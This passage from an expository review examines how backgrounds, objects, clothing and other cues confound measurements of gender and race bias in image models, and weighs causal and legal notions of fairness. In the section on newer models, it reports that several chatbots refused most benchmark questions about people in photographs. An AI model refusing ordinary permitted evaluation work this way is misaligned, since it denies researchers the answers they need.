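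That captioner dates from 2018, and newer models behave differently. In *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026) generated pictures of faceless or obscured figures in 15 occupations and discarded any with visible signs of gender. They showed the rest to four chatbots that accept images. Three of the four used gender-neutral language almost every time they were asked to describe what the person was doing. When told to guess the person's gender, all four answered "male" for every firefighter and "female" for 60 to 88% of the makeup artists. The figures gave no direct sign of gender, so the guesses must have depended on some kind of context.

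It is less clear whether the background was the context that mattered, because clothing and tools changed along with the setting. Marin-Llobet and colleagues also compared the models' internal representations of each image with words such as "man" and "woman". Ten scenes without people showed almost no association with either gender. Changing only the color of a nurse's scrubs, from blue to pink, more than doubled the female association in the one model they tested this on. A model can also identify a cue without following it. One chatbot wrote that flower shops are typically associated with women, then predicted that the florist was male.

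Associations in training data tend to carry over to models, at least for gender. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, labelled almost 200 million people in a collection of image-text pairs from the web. For each of more than two thousand words for kinds of people, such as "sailor", they calculated how often the accompanying images showed women. They then measured how much more closely a CLIP model trained on the collection matched the word with images of women than with images of men. Differences in the data accounted for 57 to 71% of the variation in CLIP's associations, depending on the test images. This is a correlation across words, and it doesn't separate backgrounds from other cues. A substantial part of the variation also remains unexplained, so an evaluator cannot infer a model's behaviour from its training data alone.

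In *Attention IoU* (Serianni, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), classifiers' predictions of blond hair and wavy hair in photographs of celebrities' faces correlated about equally strongly with their predictions of gender. But the image regions that mattered for gender overlapped more with those that mattered for blond hair (0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1) than with those that mattered for wavy hair (0.65). When the researchers weakened and strengthened the correlations in the training data, the overlap changed for wavy hair but not for blond hair. They suspect that an unlabelled cue ties blond hair to gender. Maps of these regions show only where a classifier finds its evidence, so two classifiers can use different features in the same place and still appear to overlap.

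### Skin tone, race and age

Zhao and colleagues ran the closest equivalent of these gender tests for skin tone. They had annotators judge the skin tone of people in COCO, masked the people out and trained a classifier to tell photographs of lighter-skinned people from those of darker-skinned people. Its AUC was 55.4%, barely above chance, with a margin of error of 4.9 points. The masks followed each person's outline, so the comparable figure for gender is 79.6%, not 70.8%.

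Backgrounds in COCO therefore seem to differ much less by skin tone than by gender. However, only about 7% of the annotated photographs showed darker-skinned people, which gave the classifier little to learn from. In simple counts, sinks, potted plants and toothbrushes appeared over 13 times as often with lighter-skinned people as with darker-skinned people, although lighter-skinned people were in only about seven times as many photographs. Darker-skinned people appeared more often with outdoor objects and vehicles, and farther from the centre of the image. *REVISE* (2020) found that the photographs also come from different parts of the world.

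Zhao and colleagues removed the measurable difference in backgrounds without listing its causes. They masked out the people and used a neural network to pair each photograph of a darker-skinned person with the most similar photograph of a lighter-skinned person. In the closest 40% of pairs, a classifier could no longer use the background to tell the two groups apart, with an AUC of 44.7%. However, the margin of error was 9.3 points, and only 876 of the original 10,969 photographs remained.

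For race and ancestry, most of the evidence is indirect. Girrbach and colleagues used automatically generated captions to find topics associated with each group. The topics for men labelled Middle Eastern included weapons and the military, and those for women labelled Southeast Asian included markets and fruit. These topics suggest different surroundings but are not direct measurements of them. The researchers also tried to link the racial associations in the data to those in the models, but the results were inconclusive because too few of the words occurred with images of people not labelled White.

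An evaluator comparing backgrounds between groups can also mistake the person's effect on a classifier for a difference in the scenes. In *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*, Xiang, Andrews and colleagues (2025) asked CLIP to classify the settings of photographs that people had submitted of themselves. CLIP predicted rural settings more often for people of African or Asian ancestry, which could partly reflect where those people took their photographs. When the researchers covered the person, CLIP became worse at recognising outdoor scenes and better at recognising indoor ones, so the person's presence had apparently made it more likely to predict "outdoor". This effect was particularly strong for people of African ancestry.

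Backgrounds can differ between groups even in computer-generated portraits. *Social Perception of Faces in a Vision-Language Model* (2024) compared the brightness of generated faces and found that backgrounds were slightly darker for women than for men. Backgrounds were lightest for faces generated as Asian and darkest for those generated as White.

Age has received the least attention. Garcia and colleagues found that babies and people over 65 fill the most space in photographs and children the least, and that babies tend to be nearest the centre. These are differences in framing, and no study seems to have covered the person and measured how much the background reveals about age. Suitable data are scarce. *Understanding the Representation and Representativeness of Age in AI Data Sets* (2021) lists several face datasets that include nobody over 65 and others that do not report their age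 distribution.

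## When a background changes a result more than a protected attribute does

Premise 3 of the argument says that a measured group gap mixes the effect of the protected attribute with the effect of the background. A stronger claim is that the background outweighs the attribute. This could mean any of three things, and evidence for one need not support the others:

- Individual predictions: changing the background flips more of a model's answers than changing the person's gender or race would.
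- Variation: across a collection of photographs, the background accounts for more of the differences between outputs than the protected attribute does.
- The group gap: altering the backgrounds changes the measured gap by a large amount relative to its size.

Suppose half the women and half the men in a set of photos are in offices and the rest are in kitchens. A classifier assigns "manager" to 70% of the men and 65% of the women in offices, and to 10% of the men and 5% of the women in kitchens. Moving a person from a kitchen to an office raises the rate by 60 points, while changing their gender changes it by 5. The room accounts for (60/5)² = 144 times as much of the variance in these rates as gender does. The overall gap between women and men is still 5 points, and all of it comes from gender, because both groups appear in offices equally often.

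Premise 3 concerns only the gap between groups. Showing that backgrounds change many individual predictions supports premise 1, but it doesn't establish that backgrounds contribute to that gap.

### A bookshelf behind the applicant

In 2021, journalists at the Bavarian public broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk tested a Munich start-up's software that rates job applicants' personalities from videos. MIT Technology Review's *We tested AI interview tools. Here’s what we found* names the company as Retorio. The developers say the software analyses voice, language, gestures and facial expressions.

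According to Bayerischer Rundfunk's *Blackbox Reporting* (2023), a guide to investigating algorithms, the journalists made several hundred video clips to test the software, changing one factor at a time. An actress gave the same answers in the same style while wearing different outfits, and video producers edited recordings of a more diverse group of people. The software attributed completely different character traits to the same person depending on the background.

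Inverse's *A bookshelf in your job screening video makes you more hirable* reports that the software rated an Asian test subject as much more conscientious and significantly less neurotic when he had a bookshelf or art behind him instead of a plain background. Glasses made the actress seem less conscientious, and a headscarf made her seem much less neurotic. When the journalists darkened a video of a Black woman, the software rated her as less agreeable and more neurotic. Changes to the sound had little effect.

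Retorio replied that its assessment takes such factors into account, as a normal job interview would. Its co-founder told MIT Technology Review that the software assists human recruiters and is not an automatic filter. One recruiter who had used it said he treated its evaluation as one of many data points.

The test is good evidence that a background can change individual scores in a product that employers used. It doesn't show that the background outweighs race or gender, because the journalists did not change an applicant's race or gender while keeping everything else the same. Inverse also reports the direction of each change without the scores, so it is hard to compare even the effects of the bookshelf and the headscarf, which can signal religion. Whether the bookshelf would create a gap between groups depends on how often applicants from each group sit in front of one.

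In another investigation, Bayerischer Rundfunk ran more than 3,000 pictures through four commercial services that rate how sexually suggestive an image is, and pictures of women more often received higher ratings than pictures of men. Two of the services gave a bare-chested male reporter a low score, but rated him as very suggestive after he put on a black bra, even though it covered more of his body. Part of the gap between women and men could therefore come from clothing, which can confound a comparison in the same way as a background.

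### Gender cues in four test sets

In a 2025 study, Hirota and colleagues measured how the gap changes when an evaluator alters the photographs. They used four sets of photographs with gender labels, leaving out photographs that showed several people. They first trained classifiers to predict the gender label from one kind of cue at a time.

For colour, they shrank each photograph to an 8 by 8 grid of pixels, and for lighting they used a similar grid of brightness values. For objects, they used a list of everything a detection program found. For the background, they blacked out the person. They used equal numbers of women and men, so guessing would be about 50% accurate.

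| Test set | Women | Men | Colour | Lighting | Objects | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO-gender | 1,568 | 3,156 | 56.3% | 51.0% | 76.3% | 60.9% |
| FACET | 7,009 | 21,776 | 57.0% | 49.9% | 70.6% | 62.1% |
| MIAP | 1,459 | 4,501 | 57.5% | 51.7% | 73.3% | 58.3% |
| PHASE | 4,031 | 6,831 | 68.0% | 60.1% | 81.3% | 66.3% |

Colour, objects and background predict gender better than chance in all four datasets, which extends the findings of Meister and colleagues on COCO and OpenImages. Lighting is clearly better than chance only in PHASE. As in that earlier work, the colour results partly reflect the person rather than the surroundings.

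A list of objects predicts gender much better than a picture of the background, which is odd because the background shows most of the same objects. The list may include things people wear or carry, which the blacked-out area hides. The background classifier for COCO-gender also had only about 2,500 training photographs, and may have missed much of what they contained.

### Altering the photographs

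Hirota and colleagues next altered each kind of cue at three strengths. They shifted the hue or brightness of the whole photograph by up to 10, 20 or 30 units on a scale of 0 to 255. They blacked out 10, 20 or 30% of the detected objects, but never people. They blurred everything outside the person's outline, with a blur radius of 10, 25 or 40. People who judged gender in samples of the most heavily altered photographs agreed with the original label at least 99.5% of the time.

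The researchers then gave six chatbots the original and altered photographs and asked each chatbot 81 questions about personality, skills and occupations. Their measure of bias, YGap, is the share of "Yes" answers for men minus the share for women.

The questions cover both flattering and unflattering traits, so a positive YGap doesn't necessarily mean that the model favours men. Differences on separate questions can also cancel out in the average.

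They tested five CLIP-type models by searching the photographs with 182 neutral descriptions. Here the measure was

MaxSkew@k = the larger of log(share of women / 0.5) and log(share of men / 0.5)

where the shares refer to the k best-matching photographs, and k was 1,000. It is zero when women and men appear equally often. For both kinds of model, they expressed the effect of an alteration as a relative change in the bias score M:

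Δ = 100 × |M(original) − M(altered)| / |M(original)|

Altering objects or backgrounds changed the scores most. Masking 10% of the objects or lightly blurring the background changed them by up to 175% for the chatbots and up to 43% for the CLIP-type models. Colour had a moderate effect, and lighting usually had a small one.

### The size and direction of the changes

Dividing by the original gap makes a small change look large when that gap is close to zero. The next table shows this for light blurring on COCO-gender. Gaps are in percentage points, and a negative gap means the model answered "Yes" more often for women.

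| Model | Original gap | Gap after blurring | Change in points | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | −3.69 | −3.88 | 0.19 | 6.0% |
| Qwen2-VL | 2.80 | 2.56 | 0.24 | 8.7% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | −1.13 | −3.01 | 1.88 | 165.8% |
| mPLUG-Owl3 | −0.92 | −2.53 | 1.61 | 175.4% |
| EAGLE | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.22 | 38.6% |
| InternVL-2.5 | −0.09 | 0.09 | 0.18 | excluded |

EAGLE and Qwen2-VL changed by almost the same number of points, but EAGLE's relative change was more than four times as large. Light blurring moved the gap by a median of only 0.25 points across all 24 combinations of model and test set. In three of them, it moved the gap by more than one point. The gaps for LLaVA-OneVision and mPLUG-Owl3 on COCO-gender more than doubled, which is substantial but not typical. The paper lists the gaps without margins of error.

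The changes for CLIP also look smaller when expressed as a gender's share of the top results. For ViT-B/32, the smallest of the original CLIP models tested, light blurring on COCO-gender raised the skew from 0.126 to 0.142, so the more common gender made up about 57.6% of the top results instead of 56.7%. The largest reported change, 51%, came from heavy blurring on PHASE, where the more common gender's share rose from about 60% to 65%.

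Δ also omits the direction of a change. If a gap came from differences in background, hiding the backgrounds should shrink it. But light blurring made the chatbots' gaps larger in 15 of the 24 combinations, and blurring raised the CLIP-type models' skew in 59 of 60 tests.

Blurring the background may make the person more prominent. If so, the original photographs understated how strongly these models respond to the person. Hirota and colleagues conclude that current evaluations measure responses to spurious features rather than actual gender bias, but a gap that grows when the background is blurred fits at least as well with the opposite explanation, that the background was hiding some of the models' response to gender.

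Masking objects had the reverse effect, lowering the CLIP-type models' skew in 59 of 60 tests. This is the study's best evidence that objects contribute to the gap. Still, masking 30% of the objects removed less than a quarter of the skew in nearly every case. The black patches could also reduce the skew by making photographs harder to match with any description, and some patches covered parts of people's faces. Blacking out equally large areas without objects would help separate these explanations.

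### Changes in the ranking of models

An evaluator may care more about which model has the smallest gap than about the gap's exact size. Hirota and colleagues found that masking objects could change how the models ranked. On FACET, the sizes of the gaps, ignoring direction, changed as follows.

| Model | Original photographs | 30% of objects masked |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 0.65 points | 1.10 points |
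| EAGLE | 0.68 points | 0.63 points |
| mPLUG-Owl3 | 0.72 points | 0.28 points |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 1.62 points | 0.73 points |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 1.70 points | 1.47 points |

Qwen2-VL went from the smallest of these five gaps to the second largest. But its original gap was only 0.03 points smaller than EAGLE's and 0.07 smaller than mPLUG-Owl3's, so its original rank meant little. The drop in LLaVA-1.5's gap, from 1.62 to 0.73 points, is harder to dismiss. The table leaves out InternVL-2.5, whose original gap on FACET was 0.00 points.

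The ranking of the CLIP-type models was more stable. Light blurring on COCO-gender did not change it, and heavier blurring swapped only two pairs of adjacent models. SigLIP had the most skewed results throughout.

A ranking of models can stay the same even when individual results change almost completely. In one example, SigLIP's top ten results for "A photo of an unkind person" before and after light blurring had only one photograph in common. In another, LLaVA-1.5's answer about whether someone could become a salesperson changed from "No" to "Yes" after blurring. These examples show that backgrounds can affect individual predictions, but the researchers don't report how often this happens or how often changing gender has the same effect. To compare the two effects, an evaluator would also need photographs edited to change the person while keeping the scene fixed.

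The study also provides little information about variation. If a model answers "Yes" to a single question half the time, a gender gap of 3.8 points, about the largest in the study, would mean that gender explained roughly 0.15% of the variation in its answers. Almost all the rest would come from other differences between photographs, including background, pose, age and expression. Background could easily explain more variation than gender without affecting the gap.

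### Whether sensitivity to blurring proves confounding

Hirota and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that a large Δ is a sign of confounding. As in the first example of kitchens and offices, a group's overall output rate is the average of its rates against each background, weighted by how often the group appears there. If backgrounds do not differ between groups, these weights are the same for women and men. The argument also assumes that altering the photographs does not depend on gender and leaves the overall distribution of backgrounds unchanged. The output rates then stay about the same, and so does the gap between the groups. If backgrounds do differ between groups, altering them breaks the link between background and gender, and the gap can change.

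Blurring violates the assumption about the distribution because it gives every photograph a kind of background that was previously uncommon. Suppose women and men appear in exactly the same places, and a model answers "Yes" 3 points more often for men when the background is sharp. When the background is blurred, the model relies more on the person, and the difference rises to 6 points. Δ is then 100%, even though there was no confounding.

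A small Δ does not rule out confounding. In the same example, the 36-point gap came entirely from the rooms. If blurring made the classifier 10 points less likely to answer "manager" in both kinds of room, the gap would still be 36 points and Δ would be zero. Blurring also leaves many backgrounds recognisable; a blurred sports field, for example, is still green.

The researchers have some evidence for the theory. Cues that predict gender better tended to produce larger changes when altered, with a correlation of 0.31 for the chatbots and 0.54 for the CLIP-type models. But this compares different kinds of alteration, which vary in strength. Shifting the brightness by 30 units, for example, is much milder than heavy blurring. A fairer test compares the same alteration on different photographs. Lighting clearly predicts gender only in PHASE. For ViT-L/14, a larger CLIP model, the strongest change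 in brightness altered the skew by 13.4% on PHASE and by at most 1.5% on the other sets. Two other CLIP-type models showed the same pattern more weakly, and two did not show it.

A more direct test could adapt the Mixed-Same control from ImageNet-9. An evaluator could paste each person onto the background of someone of the same gender, and then onto the background of a randomly chosen person of either gender. Pasting would damage both versions, but only the random one would make backgrounds equally common for women and men. The difference between the gender gaps in the two versions would estimate how much the backgrounds contribute.

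A simpler check is to crop the photographs. Leander Girrbach and co-authors, who devised the questions for an earlier study, had shown models only the area around the person. Hirota and colleagues chose whole photographs because these are closer to what models encounter in practice. Hirota and colleagues' criticism applies less to evaluations that use crops, though a crop can still include some background.

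### Reporting sensitivity alongside the gap

Because they consider it infeasible to clear a test set of every misleading cue, Hirota and colleagues recommend reporting each bias score together with its average Δ. They also suggest combining the two:

β = bias × (1 + αΔ)

where α sets how much weight to give to stability. If bias is the size of the original gap and Δ is a fraction rather than a percentage, the formula simplifies to

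β = |original gap| + α × |change in gap|

The combined score therefore avoids the small-denominator problem that Δ has on its own. It still does not distinguish a gap that grows under blurring from one that shrinks, although the two suggest different explanations.

The researchers' own example shows another weakness. They regard a model with a gap of 5 points and a Δ of 10% as more reliably unbiased than one with a gap of 3 points and a Δ of 50%. Those percentages correspond to average changes of 0.5 and 1.5 points. Changes of that size in either direction would put the first model's gap between 4.5 and 5.5 points and the second's between 1.5 and 4.5, so the second model's gap would never be larger than the first's. With α = 1, the second model also gets the better combined score, 4.5 against 5.5, and the first scores better only if α is greater than 2.

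The researchers excluded five of the 24 combinations from their analysis of Δ because the original gap was below half a point, yet an evaluator might especially want to check models with such small gaps. mPLUG-Owl3 had a gap of only 0.02 points on MIAP, in favour of "Yes" for men, but heavy blurring changed it to 0.64 points in the other direction.

Reporting sensitivity is still useful because readers learn that a gap depends on the photographs. An evaluation would be more informative if it gave the gap before and after each alteration, in points, with its direction and a margin of error. Readers could then see whether an alteration removed a gap, revealed one or changed it by no more than chance could explain.

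### Newer models and photographs of faces

The six chatbots in the 2025 study had only 7 to 8 billion parameters, and the researchers acknowledged that larger models might respond differently. The test is hard to repeat on newer models because many will not answer the questions. In *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models*, Hirota, Boone and colleagues (2026) tested models on a sample of prompts from the benchmark that supplied the YGap questions. GPT-5 refused 97% of them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 98%, and three open models with 27 to 38 billion parameters refused 71 to 90%. These refusals include answers such as "Unsure", so a YGap near zero may mean only that a model declines to judge anyone.

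The 2026 study therefore uses tasks that have nothing to do with the person in the photograph. The prompt presents the picture as a photograph of the user and then asks, for example, for a short story about an imaginary person. If the characters' jobs differ depending on whether the user looks like a woman or a man, the model is responding to something in the picture. The pictures come from FairFace, a collection of face photographs with little background, and the researchers matched the women and men by race and age.

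All 20 models tested wrote different stories for women and men. GPT-4o, for instance, wrote about mechanics more often for men and nurses more often for women. The gender score, which runs from 0 to 100, was 14.5 for GPT-5 and 48.0 for the worst model, InternVL3.5-14B. Those scores mean that each job or other detail in the stories was split between the genders by about 57 to 43 and 74 to 26 on average. Some of this difference may be due to chance, because a job that appears in only one story has a split of 100 to 0. Unless the researchers excluded rare items, even a model whose stories didn't depend on the picture would score above zero.

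These results make it less likely that backgrounds explain every gender gap, because FairFace photographs show little background. They do not rule out other visual cues, such as clothing or photographic style. The story task also differs too much from the earlier questions to show how much of a YGap would remain without backgrounds.

In a separate test of one model, InternVL3-14B, Hirota and colleagues compared FairFace with COCO, whose photographs show whole scenes. They asked the model either to describe each picture or to write a story for the user shown in it. They measured how much the vocabulary differed between the two collections using the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is zero when every word is equally frequent in both sets of texts. The vocabulary differed much more for descriptions than for stories, and the researchers conclude that their story method is more robust to backgrounds.

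The result is unsurprising because an accurate description of a kitchen should use different words from an accurate description of a face. The story prompt also specifies which details to include, which keeps the vocabulary similar whatever the picture shows. At most, the test shows that the contents of a picture account for more of the variation in descriptions than in stories. It does not compare women with men, so it cannot show whether backgrounds change the gap between them. Testing that would require measuring the gender gap in the stories separately for each collection, using people who are otherwise similar.

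## Which difference a fairness evaluation should measure

Whether the background is a nuisance variable depends on what an evaluator wants to know. A company that searches its staff photographs may want to know whether a search for "manager" returns women less often than men for any reason, including the background. A developer may want to know whether the classifier classifies a woman differently from a man in the same room, which requires controlling for the background.

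### The total gap and the direct effect

The total gap is the whole difference between groups as photographed:

total gap = P(label | men) − P(label | women)

The direct effect is the part that remains when only the protected attribute changes. For a given background b, it is

direct effect at b = P(label | man, b) − P(label | woman, b)

This second formula assumes that the men and women photographed against b differ in nothing else to which the classifier responds.

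Hirota and colleagues draw the situation as a causal graph, in which an arrow means that changing one thing changes another. Two paths lead from gender to the output:

gender → background → output

gender → output

The total gap includes both paths, while the direct effect includes only the path that bypasses the background. In the first example of kitchens and offices, the total gap is 58 − 22 = 36 points, but the direct effect is 0 in both kitchens (10 − 10) and offices (70 − 70).

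*What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) describes a well-known real case with the same structure. In the 1970s, Berkeley's graduate school accepted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants. Within departments, however, women were admitted at about the same rate as men or a slightly higher one. The overall rates differed because a larger share of women had applied to departments with many applicants for each place.

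When the direct effect varies between backgrounds, the overall figure depends on how the evaluator averages the effects. In the earlier example with the rooms swapped, the classifier favoured men by 30 points in offices and 15 in kitchens. To measure a controlled direct effect, the evaluator puts everyone against the same background, which gives either 30 or 15 points. To measure a natural direct effect, the evaluator keeps each photograph's own background and changes only the person. This gives 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 15 = 27 points for the photographs of women, 80% of which are in offices, and 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 15 = 18 points for the photographs of men, 20% of which are in offices.

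The total gap in that collection was zero, and removing the direct effect would create a gap. Suppose a developer made the classifier ignore gender, giving everyone the average of the women's and men's rates for their room: 55% in offices and 17.5% in kitchens. Women would then receive the label 47.5% of the time and men 25%. If rooms differ between groups and the classifier uses them, an evaluator generally cannot expect the total gap and the direct effect to both be zero.

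The arrow from gender to background is also an assumption. Women may appear in kitchens more often because they spend more time there, or because photographers and the people who assembled the collection preferred such pictures. In the second case, part of the total gap comes from how people built the collection and is not an effect of the subject's gender.

### Harm that passes through the background

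If an evaluation is meant to identify who is harmed, controlling for the background can hide the harm. In that example, an evaluator who compares women and men only within the same type of room would report no difference, even though a search for "manager" would still return fewer women. Lenders have caused similar harm by treating postcodes with mostly minority residents differently, without recording anyone's race.

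The argument for measuring the direct effect is that the total gap in one population may be a poor guide to the gap in any other. In a company where 55% of the men and 45% of the women have office portraits, the classifier that ignores gender would have a gap of 60 × 0.10 = 6 points instead of 36. An evaluator who wants to predict harm at that company should use its own photographs, since a public collection such as COCO is a poor substitute.

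A direct effect usually generalises better to other settings. The classifier that favoured men by 30 points in offices and 15 in kitchens would have an average direct effect between 15 and 30 points for any mix of the two rooms. The effect could still be different in a third setting, such as a hospital.

The two measures also lead to different repairs. Preventing a classifier from using faces would not reduce a gap that comes entirely from the rooms in the images.

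US discrimination law makes a similar distinction. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected attribute. Disparate impact means that a practice disadvantages a group, even unintentionally. In *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*, Knappenberger (2026) explains that workers bringing an impact claim had to show a significant statistical disparity caused by a specific policy. If the employer answered that the policy served a legitimate business purpose, the workers had to show that a less discriminatory alternative existed. A total gap resembles the first step of an impact claim, while a direct effect is closer to evidence of disparate treatment.

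A direct effect does not fully capture what the employment statute covers because, as Hu and Kohler-Hausmann point out, the statute also applies when sex was only one of several motivating factors.

The US government has also narrowed its use of disparate impact. The Department of Justice (2025) removed it from its regulations under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which covers federally funded programmes. The federal consumer finance regulator dropped it from fair-lending enforcement, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule* (2026). Knappenberger reports that the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in June 2026 that impact liability in employment should apply only to practices that reflect "a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination". Law360's *Justices Poised To Scrutinize Bias Test Disfavored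 By Trump* describes an upcoming Supreme Court review of the role of disparate-impact evidence in a school admissions case. These changes affect how a total gap can be used as evidence in court, but they don't change whether the disadvantaged group is worse off.

### Counterfactual fairness

A third standard can agree with either measure, depending on what causes what. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call a decision fair to an individual if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different demographic group. In simplified notation, for a person with protected attribute a and other observed characteristics x, the condition is

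P(Ŷ = y, with A set to a | x, a) = P(Ŷ = y, with A set to a′ | x, a)

Here A is the protected attribute, a′ is any other value it could take, and Ŷ is the model's prediction. The equation must hold for every possible prediction y. To calculate the right-hand side, a researcher needs a causal model. The researcher uses x and a to infer the person's unobserved characteristics, sets the attribute to a′, and recalculates everything the attribute influences.

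That last step separates counterfactual fairness from a direct effect. In an example from Kusner and colleagues, an insurer charges more for red cars because aggressive drivers prefer them and have more accidents. Members of one race also prefer red cars, but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. Changing a customer's race while holding the car fixed doesn't change the price, so the direct effect is zero. But in the causal model, changing the person's race would also change how likely they are to own a red car, and therefore the price they are likely to be charged. The pricing is therefore counterfactually unfair, even though the insurer doesn't use race to set it.

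By the same reasoning, the "manager" classifier is counterfactually unfair if gender influences which room people are in, but it could be fair if the link between women and kitchens came only from the collectors' choices. The photographs alone can't show which causal model is right. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) notes more generally that anyone applying the definition must first choose which counterfactual worlds to consider.

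Joo and Kärkkäinen adopted this definition for image classifiers but altered only the skin of the face, leaving the hair and background unchanged. Their procedure therefore measures something closer to a direct effect, and the "manager" classifier would pass it regardless of why the rooms differ.

### Where the attribute ends

Holding the background fixed is difficult because an evaluator has to decide what belongs to it. A kitchen is clearly outside the person. Hair is part of the body, but people choose its length, and the choice follows gender norms. Make-up is similar, since a classifier that recognises women by lipstick is using a cue that isn't part of the body or the setting.

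An evaluator of gender bias might want headscarves to be equally common in both groups being compared, because they are clothing. In an evaluation of religious bias, a headscarf may be the only visible sign of the attribute. Suppose a classifier assigns "professional" to 60% of photographs of women without a headscarf and 40% of photographs of women with one. If half the Muslim women in a collection wear a headscarf and none of the other women do, the gap between the two groups is 10 points. Comparing only women without headscarves reduces the gap to zero, but the classifier still assigns "professional" less often to women who wear a visible sign of their religion.

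This mistake is called over-adjustment, which means removing part of the attribute as if it were a confounder. Both over-adjustment and the opposite mistake, leaving a confounder in, can produce a misleading number, so adding more controls is not always the cautious choice.

Whether a wheelchair counts as background depends on the attribute being evaluated. An automatic tool could mask it as it would a chair or a bicycle. That may be reasonable when comparing women and men, but in an evaluation of disability it would remove the classifier's main evidence of the person's disability.

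Whether an evaluation should hold a nurse's uniform fixed depends partly on the label. If the label is "nurse", the uniform is good evidence, and an evaluator may reasonably compare women and men who both wear one. If the label is "intelligent", the uniform is not good evidence. Holding it fixed would then test whether the classifier treats women and men in the same uniform alike, but would miss any penalty for wearing the uniform, which would fall mostly on women because more of them wear it.

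### Skin tone, hair and make-up in gender classification

One experiment tried to separate several of these cues. Earlier research had found that commercial programs for classifying gender from faces made far more errors on dark-skinned women than on other groups. *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images* (Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues, 2018) tested whether skin tone itself was the reason. Most of the researchers worked at IBM, and the main program they tested was IBM's Watson. They used 1,204 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries.

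| Watson's accuracy | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Dark-skinned | 82.5% | 99.3% |
| Light-skinned | 98.5% | 99.5% |

The researchers found that nearly all the difference in skin tone between the photographs was in brightness rather than hue, so they could lighten or darken the skin without changing the rest of the face. One method shifted the brightness of all skin pixels equally. A slower method, which looked more realistic, matched the distribution of brightness in another person's skin.

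Watson scores gender from 0 for female to 1 for male. Lightening the skin of dark-skinned women changed their scores by no more than 0.1 in 86.6% of cases with the simple method and 76.6% with the realistic one. Out of 212 women, the simple method corrected the classification of 5 and the realistic method corrected 9. Darkening the skin of 296 light-skinned women caused no errors with the simple method and two with the realistic one. Muthukumar and colleagues conclude that skin type by itself has a minimal effect.

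That claim is a little too strong. Nine women are about 4% of the 212, and the gap between dark-skinned and light-skinned women was 16 points. If lightening caused no new errors, the realistic method removed about a quarter of the gap. Most of the gap remained, so most of it must come from something other than skin tone.

Hair length could explain part of the gap in Watson's accuracy between dark-skinned and light-skinned women. Watson correctly classified 75% of short-haired and 92% of long-haired dark-skinned women, compared with 90% and 99.5% of light-skinned women. Short hair was also more common among the dark-skinned women (72% against 46%). If they had the same mix of hair lengths as the light-skinned women, Watson's accuracy on them would rise by 0.26 × 17, or about 4 points. However, a large difference remains among women with hair of similar length.

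To remove hair altogether, the researchers cropped the photographs to the face and trained other classifiers on the crops. Accuracy was still 14 to 20 points lower for dark-skinned women than for light-skinned women. This shows that a gap can arise without any information about hair, but it doesn't show that Watson didn't use hair, because the crops went to different classifiers.

Finally, they looked for the smallest set of features that was enough for a classifier to label a face female or male. For women, these were mainly the lips, eyes and cheeks, and the lips were often reddened. This suggests that the classifier used make-up as a sign of being female. The researchers suspect it learned this from its training photographs of celebrities. This evidence is weaker because it comes from a simpler classifier that correctly labeled only 70.5% of the dark-skinned women.

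Whether the 16-point gap is racial depends on what race includes. If race means skin tone, most of the gap has another cause. If it also includes face shape and common hairstyles, an evaluator who controlled for those features would be over-adjusting. An evaluator can use the experiment to measure how each feature affects the gap, but not to determine which features make up race.

### Whether a protected attribute can be changed on its own

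Sen and Wasow (2016), in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, propose dividing race into elements instead of treating it as a single, unchangeable characteristic. Researchers can then expose people to one racial cue, or study an element that varies within a racial group. Lightening a face fits this approach because it changes one element and leaves the others alone. The proposal makes experiments possible but leaves open which elements make up race.

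Hu and Kohler-Hausmann raise a more basic objection. A causal graph that separates a direct effect of sex from its other effects assumes modularity, which means that a researcher can alter one arrow without changing the others or the meaning of what they connect. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that this assumption fails for sex, because many of its supposed effects are part of what defines sex as a social category.

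They compare sex to Catholicism, which is partly defined by the doctrine of papal infallibility. Being Catholic does not cause the doctrine in the way that a thrown rock causes a broken window. A researcher can find a Catholic who rejects the doctrine, but cannot remove it from the religion and assume that "Catholic" still means the same thing. They argue that, in the Berkeley case, the association between mathematics and men is similarly part of what sex means socially. The same argument applied to photographs would make the association between women and kitchens part of gender, rather than a separate cue that accompanies it.

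One thought experiment compares rejecting college applicants for having attached earlobes with rejecting them for being women. An admissions officer who does the first is being irrational or unkind. Rejecting women is a different kind of wrong because sex already shapes people's treatment, expectations and opportunities. If the wrongness comes from those social patterns, a measure that removes them to isolate sex may discard what made the treatment discriminatory.

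Hu and Kohler-Hausmann later made the same objection to controls in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters* (2024). They criticize research that defines the effect of race as the effect of perceiving someone's race. They cite experiments in which people were more likely to see a person as white in high-status clothing and as Black in low-status clothing. In another experiment, observers were more likely to interpret a push as violent if the person pushing was Black. If perceiving race includes such associations, holding them constant removes part of the effect the researcher set out to measure.

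Their argument still allows tests of discrimination. A researcher may have good reason to compare people with the same criminal record, for example, because treating them equally seems fair. But that is a moral judgment about which differences should count. They want researchers to state this judgment and their account of what race includes, instead of presenting the choice of controls as purely statistical.

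Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, replies that many experiments do not need to change race itself. In a well-known study, economists changed a signal of race by sending employers similar résumés under names associated with Black or white applicants, then counted the responses. Similarly, a researcher can't turn a forged painting into an original, but can label the same painting as original or forged and see what buyers offer. This test works even though social conventions give authenticity its value.

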